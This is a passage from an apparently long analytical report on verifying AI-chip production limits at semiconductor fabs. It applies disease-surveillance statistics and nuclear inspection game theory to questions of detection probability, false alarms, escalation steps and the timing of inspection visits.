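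The numbers for Australia's polio surveillance are close to the fab's. Doctors report children with sudden paralysis and laboratories test their stool, but only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so most infections go unnoticed. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) estimated that this system had about an 8% chance per month of detecting polio if one person in 100,000 was infected. They put the chance of a new introduction at 0.28% a month, because Australia had detected one imported case in 30 years. Starting from a 50% probability that the country was free of polio, they calculated that the probability rose to 72% after one clean year and 97% after five. It was 97.8% after both ten and twenty clean years.

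For a prevalence of one in a million, the monthly chance of detection was only 0.9%. After twenty years without a detection, the probability of freedom from infection was 69%, close to the h/p formula's result. Better sampling would have helped more than waiting. Australia was collecting adequate stool samples from only 29% of reported cases, and meeting the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and sampling would have raised monthly detection of the higher prevalence from 8% to 24%. Confidence would then have passed 99% within two years.

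### Two clean records that were wrong

Estimates like these are hard to check because nobody knows whether an undetected disease is really absent. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) includes a rare test, applying the method to the 23 months from August 2014 when Nigeria found no wild polio. Surveillance had a 5 to 9% chance per month of detecting the virus, and the calculated probability that it was gone was 85%. In July 2016, doctors found new cases in the north-eastern state of Borno. Genetic analysis linked one of the viruses to a strain last seen there in 2013, so polio had probably been circulating all along. By August 2020, when officials certified Nigeria free of wild polio, the method gave a 98% probability that it was gone.

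Nightingale and colleagues consider both results consistent with what happened. But two outcomes are a weak test, and the first is unsurprising given a 15% chance of continued infection. An earlier study had estimated a higher chance of detecting a case, more than 99% by the end of 2015 if polio persisted.

Nearly all districts in Nigeria met their surveillance targets, even though conflict had made parts of Borno inaccessible to health workers. The closed area of a fab presents inspectors with a similar problem. The average detection probability p can be respectable even if p is close to zero in that area, and clean visits elsewhere do little to lower suspicion about it.

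Sweden misjudged the size of its problem with a tapeworm that can kill people. In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) pooled ten years of tests on foxes, pigs, rodents and other animals, and calculated a 99% probability that the country was free of the parasite at the end of 2009. But a fox shot on the west coast in 2010 was carrying it, according to *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden*. A survey of 2,985 foxes then found three more infected animals, a prevalence of about 0.1%.

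Wahlström and colleagues assumed that the parasite, if present, would infect at least 1% of foxes. When they lowered the initial probability of infection from 50% to 20%, the result for 2009 did not change, but when they lowered the assumed prevalence in foxes to 0.05%, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite fell from 99% to 54%. Their conclusions for Finland and mainland Norway have held up better, since a later review, *Parasites in the changing world*, still considered both free of the parasite.

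### Rivals who disagree

Nobody can directly measure the starting suspicion or the start rate at a fab. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, notes that two analysts can interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether the other side is cheating, because they began with different beliefs about its aims. In 1987, the Reagan administration listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such agreements, responded to each one. O'Neill counts six that were mainly disputes about facts.

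The table shows how much the same clean visits would change three governments' suspicions, which start at different levels. In the last three columns, new violations can begin at a rate of 0.5% per interval, and the figures apply just before the next visit.

| Starting suspicion | No new violations: 10 clean visits | 22 | 40 | New violations possible: 10 clean visits | 22 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
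| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.08% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 13% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 16% | 8.6% | 5.6% |

If new violations are possible, the starting suspicion hardly matters after ten years. The distrustful government has become much less worried. The trusting one has become more worried despite seeing only clean visits, because it began almost certain that the fab was compliant and each new quarter gives the operator another chance to begin cheating. In the first few years, however, the two governments still disagree. After ten clean visits, the distrustful government would put the chance of a violation at 16% and the trusting one at under 4%.

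A disagreement about h lasts much longer. Suppose two governments both begin with a 5% suspicion, but one thinks the start rate is 0.1% a quarter and the other thinks it is 3%. After the same forty clean visits, the first government's suspicion is 1% and the second's is 29%.

The clean visits help only a little in judging which start rate is right. Forty clean visits over ten years are about 2.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, because a fab with a high start rate is more likely to have been caught in that time. A government that initially gave the two rates equal chances would still give the higher one a 30% chance after those visits.

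Veterinary analysts have the same difficulty. In a 2024 review, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues say that a probability of introduction is almost impossible to estimate from data because there are too few similar cases. They suggest treating it as a belief that may have a rational basis. A study of koalas on Kangaroo Island, *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations*, shows how much the assumed value can matter. After 22 years of surveillance, the probability that the island was free of a bacterium was 96.5% if the annual chance of introduction was 1%, but 39% if it was 20%. Those figures assumed that the bacterium, if present, would infect at least 1% of koalas. Assuming a prevalence of 5%, which is easier to detect, raised the probabilities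 to 99.9% and 96.7%.

Inspectors could therefore make the dispute over h less important by raising p. At p = 50%, start rates of 0.1% and 3% would lead to suspicions of 0.2% and 6%, instead of 1% and 30%. An agreement could also require enough testing to satisfy the party with the highest estimate of h, though that party would then have a reason to exaggerate its estimate.

### A start rate that the operator chooses

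Unlike the polio virus, a fab operator knows roughly how often inspectors come and how many wafers they test, and it considers this when it decides whether to cheat. If the operator knew exactly what it would gain and lose by cheating, it would either never cheat or cheat at the first good opportunity. A start rate of 0.5% describes the inspectors' uncertainty about those gains and losses and about when they might change.

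In O'Neill's model, one state decides whether to cheat, knowing how much it would gain. The other doesn't know that gain and decides whether to accuse the first after seeing the result of an imperfect test. In the main example, a poor test indicates guilt for 30% of violators and 20% of compliant states, while a better one does so for 76% of violators and 10% of compliant states.

With the better test, the probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%, because the violator is more likely to face an accusation. An innocent result then leaves a suspicion of 3.4%, compared with 50% under the poor test. The better test's accuracy would have lowered suspicion to 23% even if the probability of cheating had stayed at 53%, and deterrence accounts for the rest of the drop.

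Deterrence also makes a guilty result more ambiguous. After a guilty result, the probability of cheating is 50% under the better test and 63% under the poor one, because the observer has good reason to doubt that the other side would have risked cheating under the better test. O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to produce unambiguous evidence. By that standard, they would have rejected the better test, even though it led to less cheating and fewer false alarms.

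O'Neill chose the payoffs behind these numbers to illustrate the point, and a better test does not always improve deterrence. In another example, a new test is slightly better at catching violators and gives half as many false alarms. The observer responds by accusing more cautiously, and the probability of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) also treats cheating as a response to verification, and concludes that parties will use a better technology less often.

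For the fab, h and p are therefore linked. Doubling p from 10% to 20% halves the long-run suspicion to 2.5% if h stays the same. If the higher risk of detection also halves h, suspicion settles at 1.25%. Cutting sampling lowers p and may also raise h, in which case the h/p formula with a fixed h would understate the harm.

### Visiting more often when suspicion rises

Inspectors with a limited budget want to spend it where suspicion is highest. The animal health code of the World Organisation for Animal Health advises authorities to consider the risk of a disease being introduced when deciding how often to test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the IAEA may likewise inspect a state's nuclear waste less often and concentrate on uranium enrichment if it believes the state has no plant for extracting plutonium.

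A clean record can also justify smaller samples. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* describes repeated surveys for a cattle disease in which the confidence remaining from one survey reduced the sample needed for the next by 60 to 80%. This reduction was possible mainly because the country imported few live animals from places with worse disease control.

The same saving would be dangerous at a fab. If inspectors responded to a clean record by cutting their sample from ten wafers to four, the long-run suspicion would rise from 5% to about 13%, and a cut to two would raise it to 25%. Both figures assume that h stays at 0.5%, but an operator that knew the rule could comply for a few years and start violating after the cut. Inspectors could avoid rewarding this by never cutting the sample below a fixed minimum, however clean the record.

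Raising the effort after new information is easier to justify. Suppose a tip increases suspicion from 5% to 30%. Even if no new violations could begin, inspectors would need 20 clean visits at p = 10% to bring suspicion back to 5%, which would take five years at the usual pace. A single visit that tested 209 wafers could do the same in about a day, if the test is perfect and the operator cannot move the illicit wafers out of reach.

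The operator would notice such a visit and, if it is cheating, learn that inspectors suspect something. It could then halt illicit wafer starts, improve its concealment or remove evidence before the next visit. Stopping the violation would be a partial success for the agreement, but inspectors would then learn little from a clean follow-up visit about what had happened earlier. The visit might also expose the source of the tip, especially if inspectors went straight to one storage area. That matters because the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

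Governments may also hesitate to request an extra visit. AMC Insights (2026) proposes an AI treaty with routine visits to the most important sites and further inspections when monitoring data, including electricity use and semiconductor exports, show an anomaly. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger removes the need for an accusation, but an operator can try to stay just below a public threshold.

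Inspectors can make extra visits less revealing by making some at random. Suppose they have real grounds for suspicion in one out of every fifty quarters, and also randomly choose one in ten quarters for a large visit. An outsider who saw a large visit would put the chance that suspicion had prompted it at about one in six. A guilty operator would put the chance higher, since it knows there is something to suspect, but it could not be sure.

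## False alarms over many visits

The calculations so far assume that a compliant fab passes every visit. In practice, inspectors would sometimes raise a false alarm. If false alarms are independent from one visit to the next, the chance of at least one in k visits follows the same formula as detection, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is now the false-alarm rate per visit.

If each visit has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over forty visits in ten years is 33%. It rises to 87% if the chance per visit is 5%, the ceiling usually quoted from the 1977 safeguards advice. To keep the ten-year chance below 5%, inspectors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per visit.

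An agreement would probably cover several fabs. Quarterly visits to 20 fabs add up to 800 visits in ten years, which would produce an average of eight false alarms if the false-alarm rate were 1% per visit and 40 if it were 5%.

Testing more wafers per visit raises the chance of a false alarm. If a visit that tests ten wafers has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the test wrongly flags about one legitimate wafer in 1,000. At that rate, if inspectors tested 69 wafers per visit to get a 50% chance of detecting the continuing violation, they would raise a false alarm on 6.7% of visits to a compliant fab.

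### Which checks cause false alarms

Checks of records and quantities would probably cause most false alarms. Staff can enter the wrong product code for a lot, so that an ordinary wafer does not match its description. When a layer prints badly, the fab may strip off the light-sensitive film and expose the wafer again. This process, called rework, leaves a log with more lithography steps than the declared product needs. Fabs also run engineering wafers to try out recipes or adjust machines, and these can follow an unusual route and never become a product. Any check that compares a measurement with a limit will also sometimes raise a false alarm because the measurement is imprecise.

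Identifying an undeclared AI design on a patterned wafer should hardly ever cause a false alarm. The imaginary fab has no declared AI chips, so a mix-up between two permitted lots could not explain the design. Someone might have forgotten to declare a customer's prototype, for example, but such innocent explanations would be rare and easy to check.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) draws a similar distinction for nuclear inspections. Inspectors who use attribute sampling may miss a violation but do not raise false alarms, whereas those who use variable sampling, which relies on quantitative measurements, cannot avoid false alarms.

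### What one alarm means

Suppose a check raises an alarm on 10% of visits to a cheating fab and 1% of visits to a compliant one. If 50 of 1,000 fabs are cheating, a round of visits produces five alarms at those fabs and nine or ten at the other 950. By Bayes' rule, an alarm therefore raises the probability that a fab is cheating from 5% to about 34%. That justifies a follow-up, but an accusation at this point would be wrong about two times in three.

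The same alarm would raise a trusting government's suspicion from 1% to 9% and a distrustful one's from 30% to 81%.

A second test can settle most of the doubt if inspectors apply it to the wafer that caused the alarm. Suppose it flags 90% of illicit wafers and 1% of legitimate ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. The probability that the wafer is illicit then rises from 34% to 98% if the second test also flags it, and falls to 5% if it does not.

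Another ordinary visit would be much less useful. A second alarm would raise suspicion to 84%, but a cheating fab would pass that visit 90% of the time, and a clean result would lower suspicion only to 32%.

Requiring a second test to confirm an alarm before reporting a violation reduces the chance of reporting a false alarm over forty visits from 33% to 0.4%, while the chance of detecting the continuing violation falls only from 98.5% to 97.7%. These figures assume that the two tests make errors independently. If both tests compare the wafer with the same mistaken database entry, they will make the same error. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the probability of a violation after a confirmed alarm would be 49%.

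### Where to set the threshold

For checks based on quantities, inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should count as an alarm. Suppose they compare the number of wafers started each quarter with the number of phone chips delivered. The continuing violation makes about 1% of the expected chips disappear. In a compliant fab, the shortfall also varies from quarter to quarter around its usual level, and here its standard deviation is assumed to be two-thirds of a percentage point. With normally distributed variation, the choices look like this:

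| Shortfall that triggers an alarm | False alarms per visit | At least one in 40 visits | Detection of the continuing violation, per visit | Suspicion after an alarm, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 10% | 98.5% | 59% | 24% |
| 1.10% | 5% | 87% | 44% | 32% |
| 1.55% | 1% | 33% | 20% | 52% |
| 2.06% | 0.1% | 4% | 6% | 75% |

A higher threshold makes alarms rarer and more convincing, but it also misses more violations. A high threshold still works for the continuing violation, because even in the last row, forty visits have a 90% chance of detecting it. The short run affects only about one quarterly count, with a shortfall of 0.83%, so the chance of detecting it is only 14% with the 1.55% threshold and 3% with the 2.06% threshold.

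All of this assumes that inspectors know the fab's usual losses. An operator that cheated from the beginning could pass off the missing 1% as normal losses. But if inspectors guard against this by assuming an excellent yield, an honest fab with an average yield will seem to be hiding chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the same problem in data centres, where inspectors who assume that AI chips run very efficiently may find that an honest operator cannot account for all its computing time. It suggests assuming an efficiency that operators can achieve in practice, and giving them technical help to reach it.

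### Do false alarms change the best time to visit?

In 2011, Avenhaus and Krieger examined whether false alarms should affect the dates of unannounced inspections. Their model covers one nuclear facility for a year. Inspectors fix the dates of two unannounced inspections in advance, and a full check at the end of the year always detects any violation. The operator knows the number of inspections but not their dates, and can begin a violation only at the start of the year or right after an inspection.

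Each inspection has a fixed chance of missing a violation and a fixed chance of raising a false alarm, though false alarms can occur only while no violation has begun. The operator gains more from cheating the longer it goes undetected, but is penalized when caught. Each false alarm leaves both sides worse off, and the year then continues as before.

If each inspection finds an existing violation half the time and there are no false alarms, the best inspection dates are 3 and 6 months into the year. With false alarms, the best dates move to about 2 and 4.5 months in the paper's numerical example, where the false-alarm rate times the operator's cost per false alarm equals a tenth of what the operator would gain from a year of undetected cheating.

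Avenhaus and Krieger expect false alarms to have very little effect in practice. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a cost equal to one month's gain, the formulas move both dates by less than half a day. They conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when choosing dates, although resolving the alarms may cause technical and organisational problems.

This conclusion is a little less secure for a fab, because false alarms matter more when inspections are weaker. If each inspection had only a 10% chance of finding the violation, a 5% false-alarm rate and a cost of half a year's gain would move the first inspection from day 30 to day 22. A fab would also have no annual check that was certain to find a violation.

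False alarms have a larger effect on deterrence. In the model, they fall mostly on compliant operators, which makes compliance less attractive. In the numerical example, they raise the penalty needed to deter cheating from six months' worth of gains to seven and a half.

False alarms can also reveal to the operator that an inspection has taken place. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) models inspections that the operator notices only if the inspector raises a false alarm. A fab operator would notice a visit, but it might not know when inspectors were checking sensor data remotely.

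### Choosing the false-alarm rate

Inspectors usually adopt a conventional false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 5%. In their 2020 book, Avenhaus and Krieger propose choosing the rate for its effect on the operator and announcing it in advance. A higher rate makes the test more sensitive, which helps deter cheating. But too high a rate can weaken deterrence, because an operator that expects frequent false alarms anyway has less reason to comply. For some payoffs, no rate deters cheating. Otherwise, inspectors should choose the lowest rate that does, because false alarms also harm them.

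In one of the book's examples, inspectors make one unannounced visit a year and use a test as sensitive as the chip count in the table. The penalty is two-thirds of a year's gain from cheating, and the operator loses a sixth of a year's gain from a false alarm. The lowest false-alarm rate that deters cheating is then about 4.3%, so the operator would cheat at a rate of 1%, even though that rate seems more careful.

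Avenhaus and Krieger note that nobody has used this method in practice, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs. But it shows that a very low false-alarm rate is not always best. A rate of 4.3% would give an 83% chance of at least one false alarm over forty visits, so an agreement that adopted it would need a reliable way to resolve them. The model assumes that the two sides always clear up a false alarm beyond doubt.

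### Telling a fault from a violation

That assumption may not hold between rival states. A mismatch in the data could come from deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, or a mistake by the checking software, and inspectors can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper on monitoring data centres. Deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every fault as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

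Both dangers apply to fabs. If an operator had a 20% chance of being detected but could explain away half of the detections, its effective chance of being caught would be 10%, and the penalty needed to deter it would more than double. If inspectors instead treated every alarm as cheating, they would make about eight wrongful accusations in ten years across 20 compliant fabs, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

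An operator could also make innocent anomalies more common before it starts to cheat. Suppose careless labelling raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. A cheating fab would then cause an alarm on about 19% of visits, counting both real detections and labelling errors, and an alarm would raise the estimated chance that the fab is cheating from 5% to only 9%. Inspectors who had investigated several harmless labelling errors might not look closely at the next alarm. An agreement could discourage this by making poor record-keeping itself a breach.

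### Escalating in agreed steps

Cankaya recommends testing the system before it goes into use to establish which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Cankaya also proposes that the parties agree on a series of steps, each with more disclosure and investigation than the last, that reliably ends by attributing an anomaly to either technical error or malice.

At a fab, inspectors might begin by sealing the suspect lot and testing the same wafer with a different instrument. If the doubt remained, the operator would have a few days to explain the anomaly from its records. Inspectors could then test the other wafers in the lot and any lots with a similar history, and send some to an outside laboratory. The dispute would go to governments only after that. Most false alarms would end at the first or second step, without exposing many trade secrets.

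Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The complaining state can request a challenge inspection, an extra inspection to investigate a specific suspicion. The treaty's Executive Council can ask for more documentation and hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require additional monitoring or make the violating state give up AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections in six of the eight proposals they compare.

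An agreement could also limit how many unexplained alarms it tolerates. If the chance of an alarm on each visit is 10% at a fab with a continuing violation and 1% at a compliant one, the chance of at least two alarms in forty visits is 92% at the first and 6% at the second. Acting only on the second alarm would work fairly well against a continuing violation, provided that a single lasting fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument, did not cause both alarms. It would hardly ever catch a short run, because such a run is usually in the fab for only one quarterly visit.

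The steps work best when there is a wafer to retest. A shortfall in last quarter's phone chips leaves inspectors with nothing to seal, and even an honest operator may be unable to explain it. Five days could also be long enough for an operator to scrap or remove other illicit lots unless inspectors stay in the building. Each further step exposes more of the manufacturing process, so a rival could exploit minor anomalies to learn trade secrets. Honest and guilty operators alike might refuse access to protect those secrets.

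Some cases will therefore reach the last step unresolved, and governments will have to judge them politically. They would agree more easily on smaller consequences, such as more frequent visits or a wider sample, than on a finding of guilt. Cankaya leaves open which procedure would satisfy both sides and asks what AI verification could learn from inspections of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

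## Timing a violation between visits

An operator that knows when inspectors will come can choose when to cheat. How much this helps depends on the evidence inspectors look for. If they test ten wafers in process every three months, their chance of catching the short run is 8% no matter when it starts. Timing matters more for evidence that stays equally visible throughout the run. For example, the operator needs the masks for the AI chip in the building until the last illicit wafer has its final layers. Suppose a search of the mask store has a 10% chance of finding them on any visit during the run's visible window of five and a half months.

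### Three schedules with one visit per quarter

If visits come exactly three months apart and the operator doesn't know the dates, the run starts at a random point between two visits. Five times out of six, two visits fall inside the window and together have a 19% chance of finding the masks. Otherwise only one visit falls inside it and has a 10% chance, so the overall chance of detection is 17.5%.

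An operator that knows the inspection dates starts the violation just after a visit, so only one visit falls inside the window and the chance of detection is 10%.

Inspectors could instead come at random, with the same chance of a visit every day (about 1 in 91) however recently they last came. An average of 1.83 visits then fall inside the window, and the chance of detection is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 5.5/3) ≈ 17%

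The chance of detection is the same whenever the operator starts, because past visits don't help predict future ones. It is slightly below 17.5% because random visits sometimes bunch together. There is a 16% chance that no visit takes place during the run.

Knowing the inspection dates helps the operator even more if it can shorten the run. Suppose it starts illicit wafers over a month and a half and rushes each one through the fab in another month and a half. The whole run of 300 wafers, enough for 12,000 working dies, then fits between two quarterly visits.

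| Schedule | Short run, search for masks | Rushed run of 300 wafers, test of ten wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months, dates unknown to the operator | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Every three months, dates known | 10% | 0% |
| Random dates, one visit per quarter on average | 17% | 2.4% |

Random visits have a 2.4% chance of catching a single rushed run, but the operator could repeat the run every quarter. Over forty runs in ten years, random visits would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Visits on known dates would never catch any, and the operator would end up with 480,000 dies.

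### When periodic visits are best

Nuclear safeguards researchers have nevertheless found that periodic visits are often the best schedule. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, compare two analyses of the same problem that reached opposite conclusions. In 1991, Canty and Avenhaus considered a site such as a spent fuel pool, where inspectors might choose four of twelve monthly opportunities at random. They found that a random schedule detects a diversion sooner on average than a periodic one. A year later, Sanborn found that no schedule in a wide class detects a diversion sooner on average than periodic visits.

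Canty and Avenhaus assumed that the operator must choose the starting date of its violation before the year begins. Sanborn dropped that assumption, so the operator can watch inspectors come and go before deciding.

The continuing violation shows why this matters. At p = 10%, inspectors need ten visits on average to find it. If the operator starts just after a visit, ten quarterly visits take 30 months. Ten visits on random dates that average three months apart also take 30 months, because the longer and shorter gaps balance out. Randomness therefore gains nothing against an operator that waits for a visit before starting. If the operator starts at an arbitrary moment instead, the first periodic visit comes after a month and a half on average, and detection takes 28.5 months. Random visits would still take 30. (These figures ignore the initial build-up of illicit wafers.)

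The other common criterion is the chance of detecting a violation by a deadline. Sanborn and Lu report that the best strategy under this criterion is to divide the year into intervals as long as the deadline and visit at the end of each with a fixed probability. With enough inspectors, that probability is 100%, so the visits are periodic.

Quarterly visits do poorly against the short run because they guarantee only one visit in any five and a half months, and an operator who knows the dates can avoid a second. If inspectors came every five and a half months and did 1.83 times as much checking on each visit, they would have a 17.6% chance of finding the masks even if they published the dates, which is slightly better than random visits with the same total effort.

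But this schedule works only if inspectors know how long the violation takes. An operator that can pay for rush processing has some control over that length, and if it shortened the run to four months, it could fit the run between two of the published dates. Random visits protect against runs whose length inspectors have misjudged.

### A quota that the operator can count

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector and an operator each choose the best strategy against the other. In their 2020 book, Avenhaus and Krieger trace the earliest known game about inspection timing to Melvin Dresher in 1962. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the operator can count the visits as they happen. Dresher suggested using the game to plan the verification of a nuclear test ban. The two sides were soon arguing over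 whether the treaty's annual quota should be three or seven inspections.

The smallest case has two half-years and one visit. Suppose the operator can cheat at most once, a visit in the same half-year always catches it, and being caught costs as much as succeeding gains. The operator's results are:

| | Operator cheats in the first half-year | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit in the first half-year | caught: −1 | cheats safely in the second half-year: +1 |
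| Inspectors wait | succeeds: +1 | complies, because a visit is certain: 0 |

If inspectors visit in the first half-year with probability q, cheating at once gives the operator an average gain of (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, and waiting gives it q. Inspectors do best to make these equal, which requires q = 1/3 and leaves the operator with an average gain of 1/3. By similar reasoning, the operator should cheat in the first half-year with probability 1/3. On average, over nine such years, the operator would be caught once, cheat successfully four times, and comply four times. Two of the successes would come after inspectors had used up their visit.

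If the operator had to choose in advance which half-year to cheat in, inspectors could toss a coin to decide when to go. Cheating would then succeed half the time. If the penalty equaled the gain, the operator would gain nothing on average, and any larger penalty would deter cheating.

An operator that counts visits is much harder to deter. If the penalty rises to nine times the gain from cheating, inspectors can save their visit for later more often, going in the first half-year only one time in eleven. The operator's average gain falls to 1/11 of the gain from cheating, but no penalty can bring it to zero, because the operator loses nothing by waiting and, if the visit comes early, can cheat for the rest of the year without risk.

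Krieger and Avenhaus compare a fixed number of visits with a fixed average number, and note that the fixed number does not deter violations in this sense. If inspectors tossed a coin in each half-year to decide whether to visit, they would still average one visit a year, but a visit in spring would not rule out another in autumn. Every violation would face a 50% chance of detection, and a penalty larger than the gain would deter it. The drawback is an uneven workload, with no visits in a quarter of years and two in another quarter, which may also cost more.

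Counting visits helps the operator less when each visit is less likely to detect a violation. If that chance is p = 10%, even an operator that is certain a visit is coming will refrain from a violation only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. Below that threshold, inspectors can do no better than to make a visit equally likely in each half-year, which gives a 5% chance of detecting a violation in either one.

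At the imaginary fab, inspectors could use up a quota of four visits a year early. If they choose the four dates at random, all four fall in the first nine months in 32% of years. An operator that knows the quota can then count on at least three months without visits, enough for the rushed run. In 9% of years, the fourth visit leaves at least five and a half months, enough for the whole short run. Both figures understate the chance of gaps this long, since a gap lasts until the first visit of the next year, which may not come in January.

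A rule of one visit per quarter on a random date has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the visit comes in the first week, the operator knows that nobody will return until the next quarter, and the next visit has a better than 90% chance of being more than three months away. The operator might have to wait about three years for such an early visit, but it can comply until then. If visits instead occur at random at a constant rate averaging one per quarter, the chance of three months without a visit is always 37%, and the operator cannot tell when such a gap has begun.

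### Several violations

Dresher's main game allows only one violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lets the operator cheat repeatedly and gives each successful violation its own value. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last theft matters most because it completes a bomb. Illicit chip production could be similar if the operator needs several batches for a useful cluster. In the model, the game ends when inspectors catch the operator, but the operator keeps what it has already gained.

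Suppose n periods and m visits remain, and being caught costs b times what that violation would have gained. Let r₁ be the value of the first successful violation, r₂ that of the second, and so on. The operator's average gain, when both sides play as well as they can, is

[r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + …] / [bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. With two periods, one visit, one violation and b = 1, this gives 1/(1 + 2), the same 1/3 as before.

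For twelve months and four visits, again with b = 1, an operator that can cheat only once gains on average 330/794, or 0.42, of the value of a successful violation. If it can cheat up to eight times, its average gain rises to 792/794, almost the value of one success. The increase is modest because being caught ends the series, but once the visits run out, the operator can cheat in every remaining month.

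In both cases, the inspectors' best strategy is to visit in the first month with a probability of 29%. This is slightly less than the one in three that an even spread would give, because a visit used early is not available later. Von Stengel shows that this probability depends on b and the number of periods and visits left, but not on how many violations the operator intends or what each is worth. This helps because inspectors would not know whether the operator had already cheated in a month when they stayed away.

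Inspectors can also gain by announcing the odds of a visit and keeping to them. Von Stengel finds that the operator then complies as long as any visits remain. In the example with two half-years, it cheats only after an early visit has used up the quota, which happens in a third of years. Without the commitment, it cheats in five years out of nine. The announcement doesn't reveal the dates, so inspectors can still arrive unexpectedly.

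### Catching a violation as early as possible

Avenhaus and Krieger classify models of inspection timing by four features. Inspectors may want to detect a violation as early as possible or by a deadline. Visits may take place at any time or only on certain dates. Each side may plan in advance or decide as it goes. Inspections may be free of error, or inspectors may miss violations or raise false alarms. These options combine into 36 types of model, many of them unsolved. In Dresher's game, inspectors must detect the violation within the period in which it occurs, and both sides decide as they go.

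In a model that Diamond published in 1982, the inspector and the operator both plan in advance, and the operator wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. Diamond was studying equipment that might fail unnoticed at the worst possible moment, but the same mathematics applies to an operator that chooses that moment deliberately. The inspector makes one visit during a period of length t, and a thorough check at the end finds any violation that the visit missed. Avenhaus and Krieger extend the model to visits that find an existing violation only with probability p.

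If the operator starts at time s, the final check would catch it after t − s. A visit at a later time x would catch it t − x sooner than that, if the visit finds the violation. If q(x) is the probability density of the visit date, the expected detection time is

(t − s) − p ∫ (t − x) q(x) dx

where the integral covers visit dates after s. Inspectors want to leave the operator no favourite starting date, so they choose q to make this expression the same for every s. Each day that the operator delays costs it one day of undetected cheating. To balance this, the delay must reduce the time it expects to lose to the visit by the same amount, which requires p(t − s)q(s) = 1, or

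q(s) = 1/[p(t − s)]

The visit therefore becomes more likely as time passes, until the probabilities add up to 1 when t·e^(−p) of the period remains. Inspectors never visit after this cut-off. An operator that starts at the cut-off stays undetected until the final check, so its expected time to detection is t·e^(−p), and every earlier start gives the same expected time. The operator can guarantee this average by starting on the first day with probability e^(−p) and otherwise choosing a random date before the cut-off.

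With one perfect visit in a year, the expected detection time is 4.4 months. It rises to 7.3 months at p = 50% and 10.9 months at p = 10%.

### An operator that watches

The operator might instead decide on the first day whether to start, and decide again after the visit. If the visit comes at time x, starting at once gives an expected detection time of px + (1 − p)t, and starting just after the visit gives t − x. Inspectors should again make the two equal by visiting at x = pt/(1 + p), which gives an expected detection time of t/(1 + p).

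| Per-visit detection probability (p) | Operator plans in advance: latest visit | Expected detection time | Operator watches: best visit date | Expected detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6 months | 4.4 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 50% | 4.7 months | 7.3 months | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 10.9 months | 1.1 months | 10.9 months |

Watching gains the operator seven weeks if the visit is certain to detect a violation, but only about a day and a half at p = 10%. A visit with a low chance of detection will probably miss the violation, so it matters little whether the operator starts before or after it.

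With k visits, the expected time to detect a violation by the watching operator is t/(1 + kp). For three perfect visits in a year plus the final check, this is 3.0 months. If the operator had to plan in advance, three perfect visits on well-chosen random dates would reduce it to 1.8 months.

Those random dates would not work against an operator that sees each visit, because Diamond's solution sets all the dates with a single random number. With two perfect visits in a year, the first comes in the first 5.0 months and the second between 5.0 and 9.4 months, and the later the first visit is, the later the second. An operator that sees the first visit can therefore work out the date of the second.

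Inspectors can announce their dates at the start of the year without being at a disadvantage against an operator who is watching them. Avenhaus and Krieger show that inspectors could also randomise around those dates, but this would not improve the expected detection time. Krieger and Avenhaus find that inspectors do equally well if they choose each date only after the previous visit, so they can do whatever is easier to organise. Avenhaus and Krieger left visit-by-visit planning out of their 2010 study because inspection authorities would find it hard to carry out.

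Publishing inspection dates may still be unsafe for a fab agreement, because the result holds only if harm grows steadily with time, so that detection after four months is exactly twice as bad as detection after two. If the operator instead has a deadline, it gains everything by finishing in time. Known quarterly dates then cut the chance of finding the masks from 17.5% to 10%, and the chance of catching the rushed run to zero.

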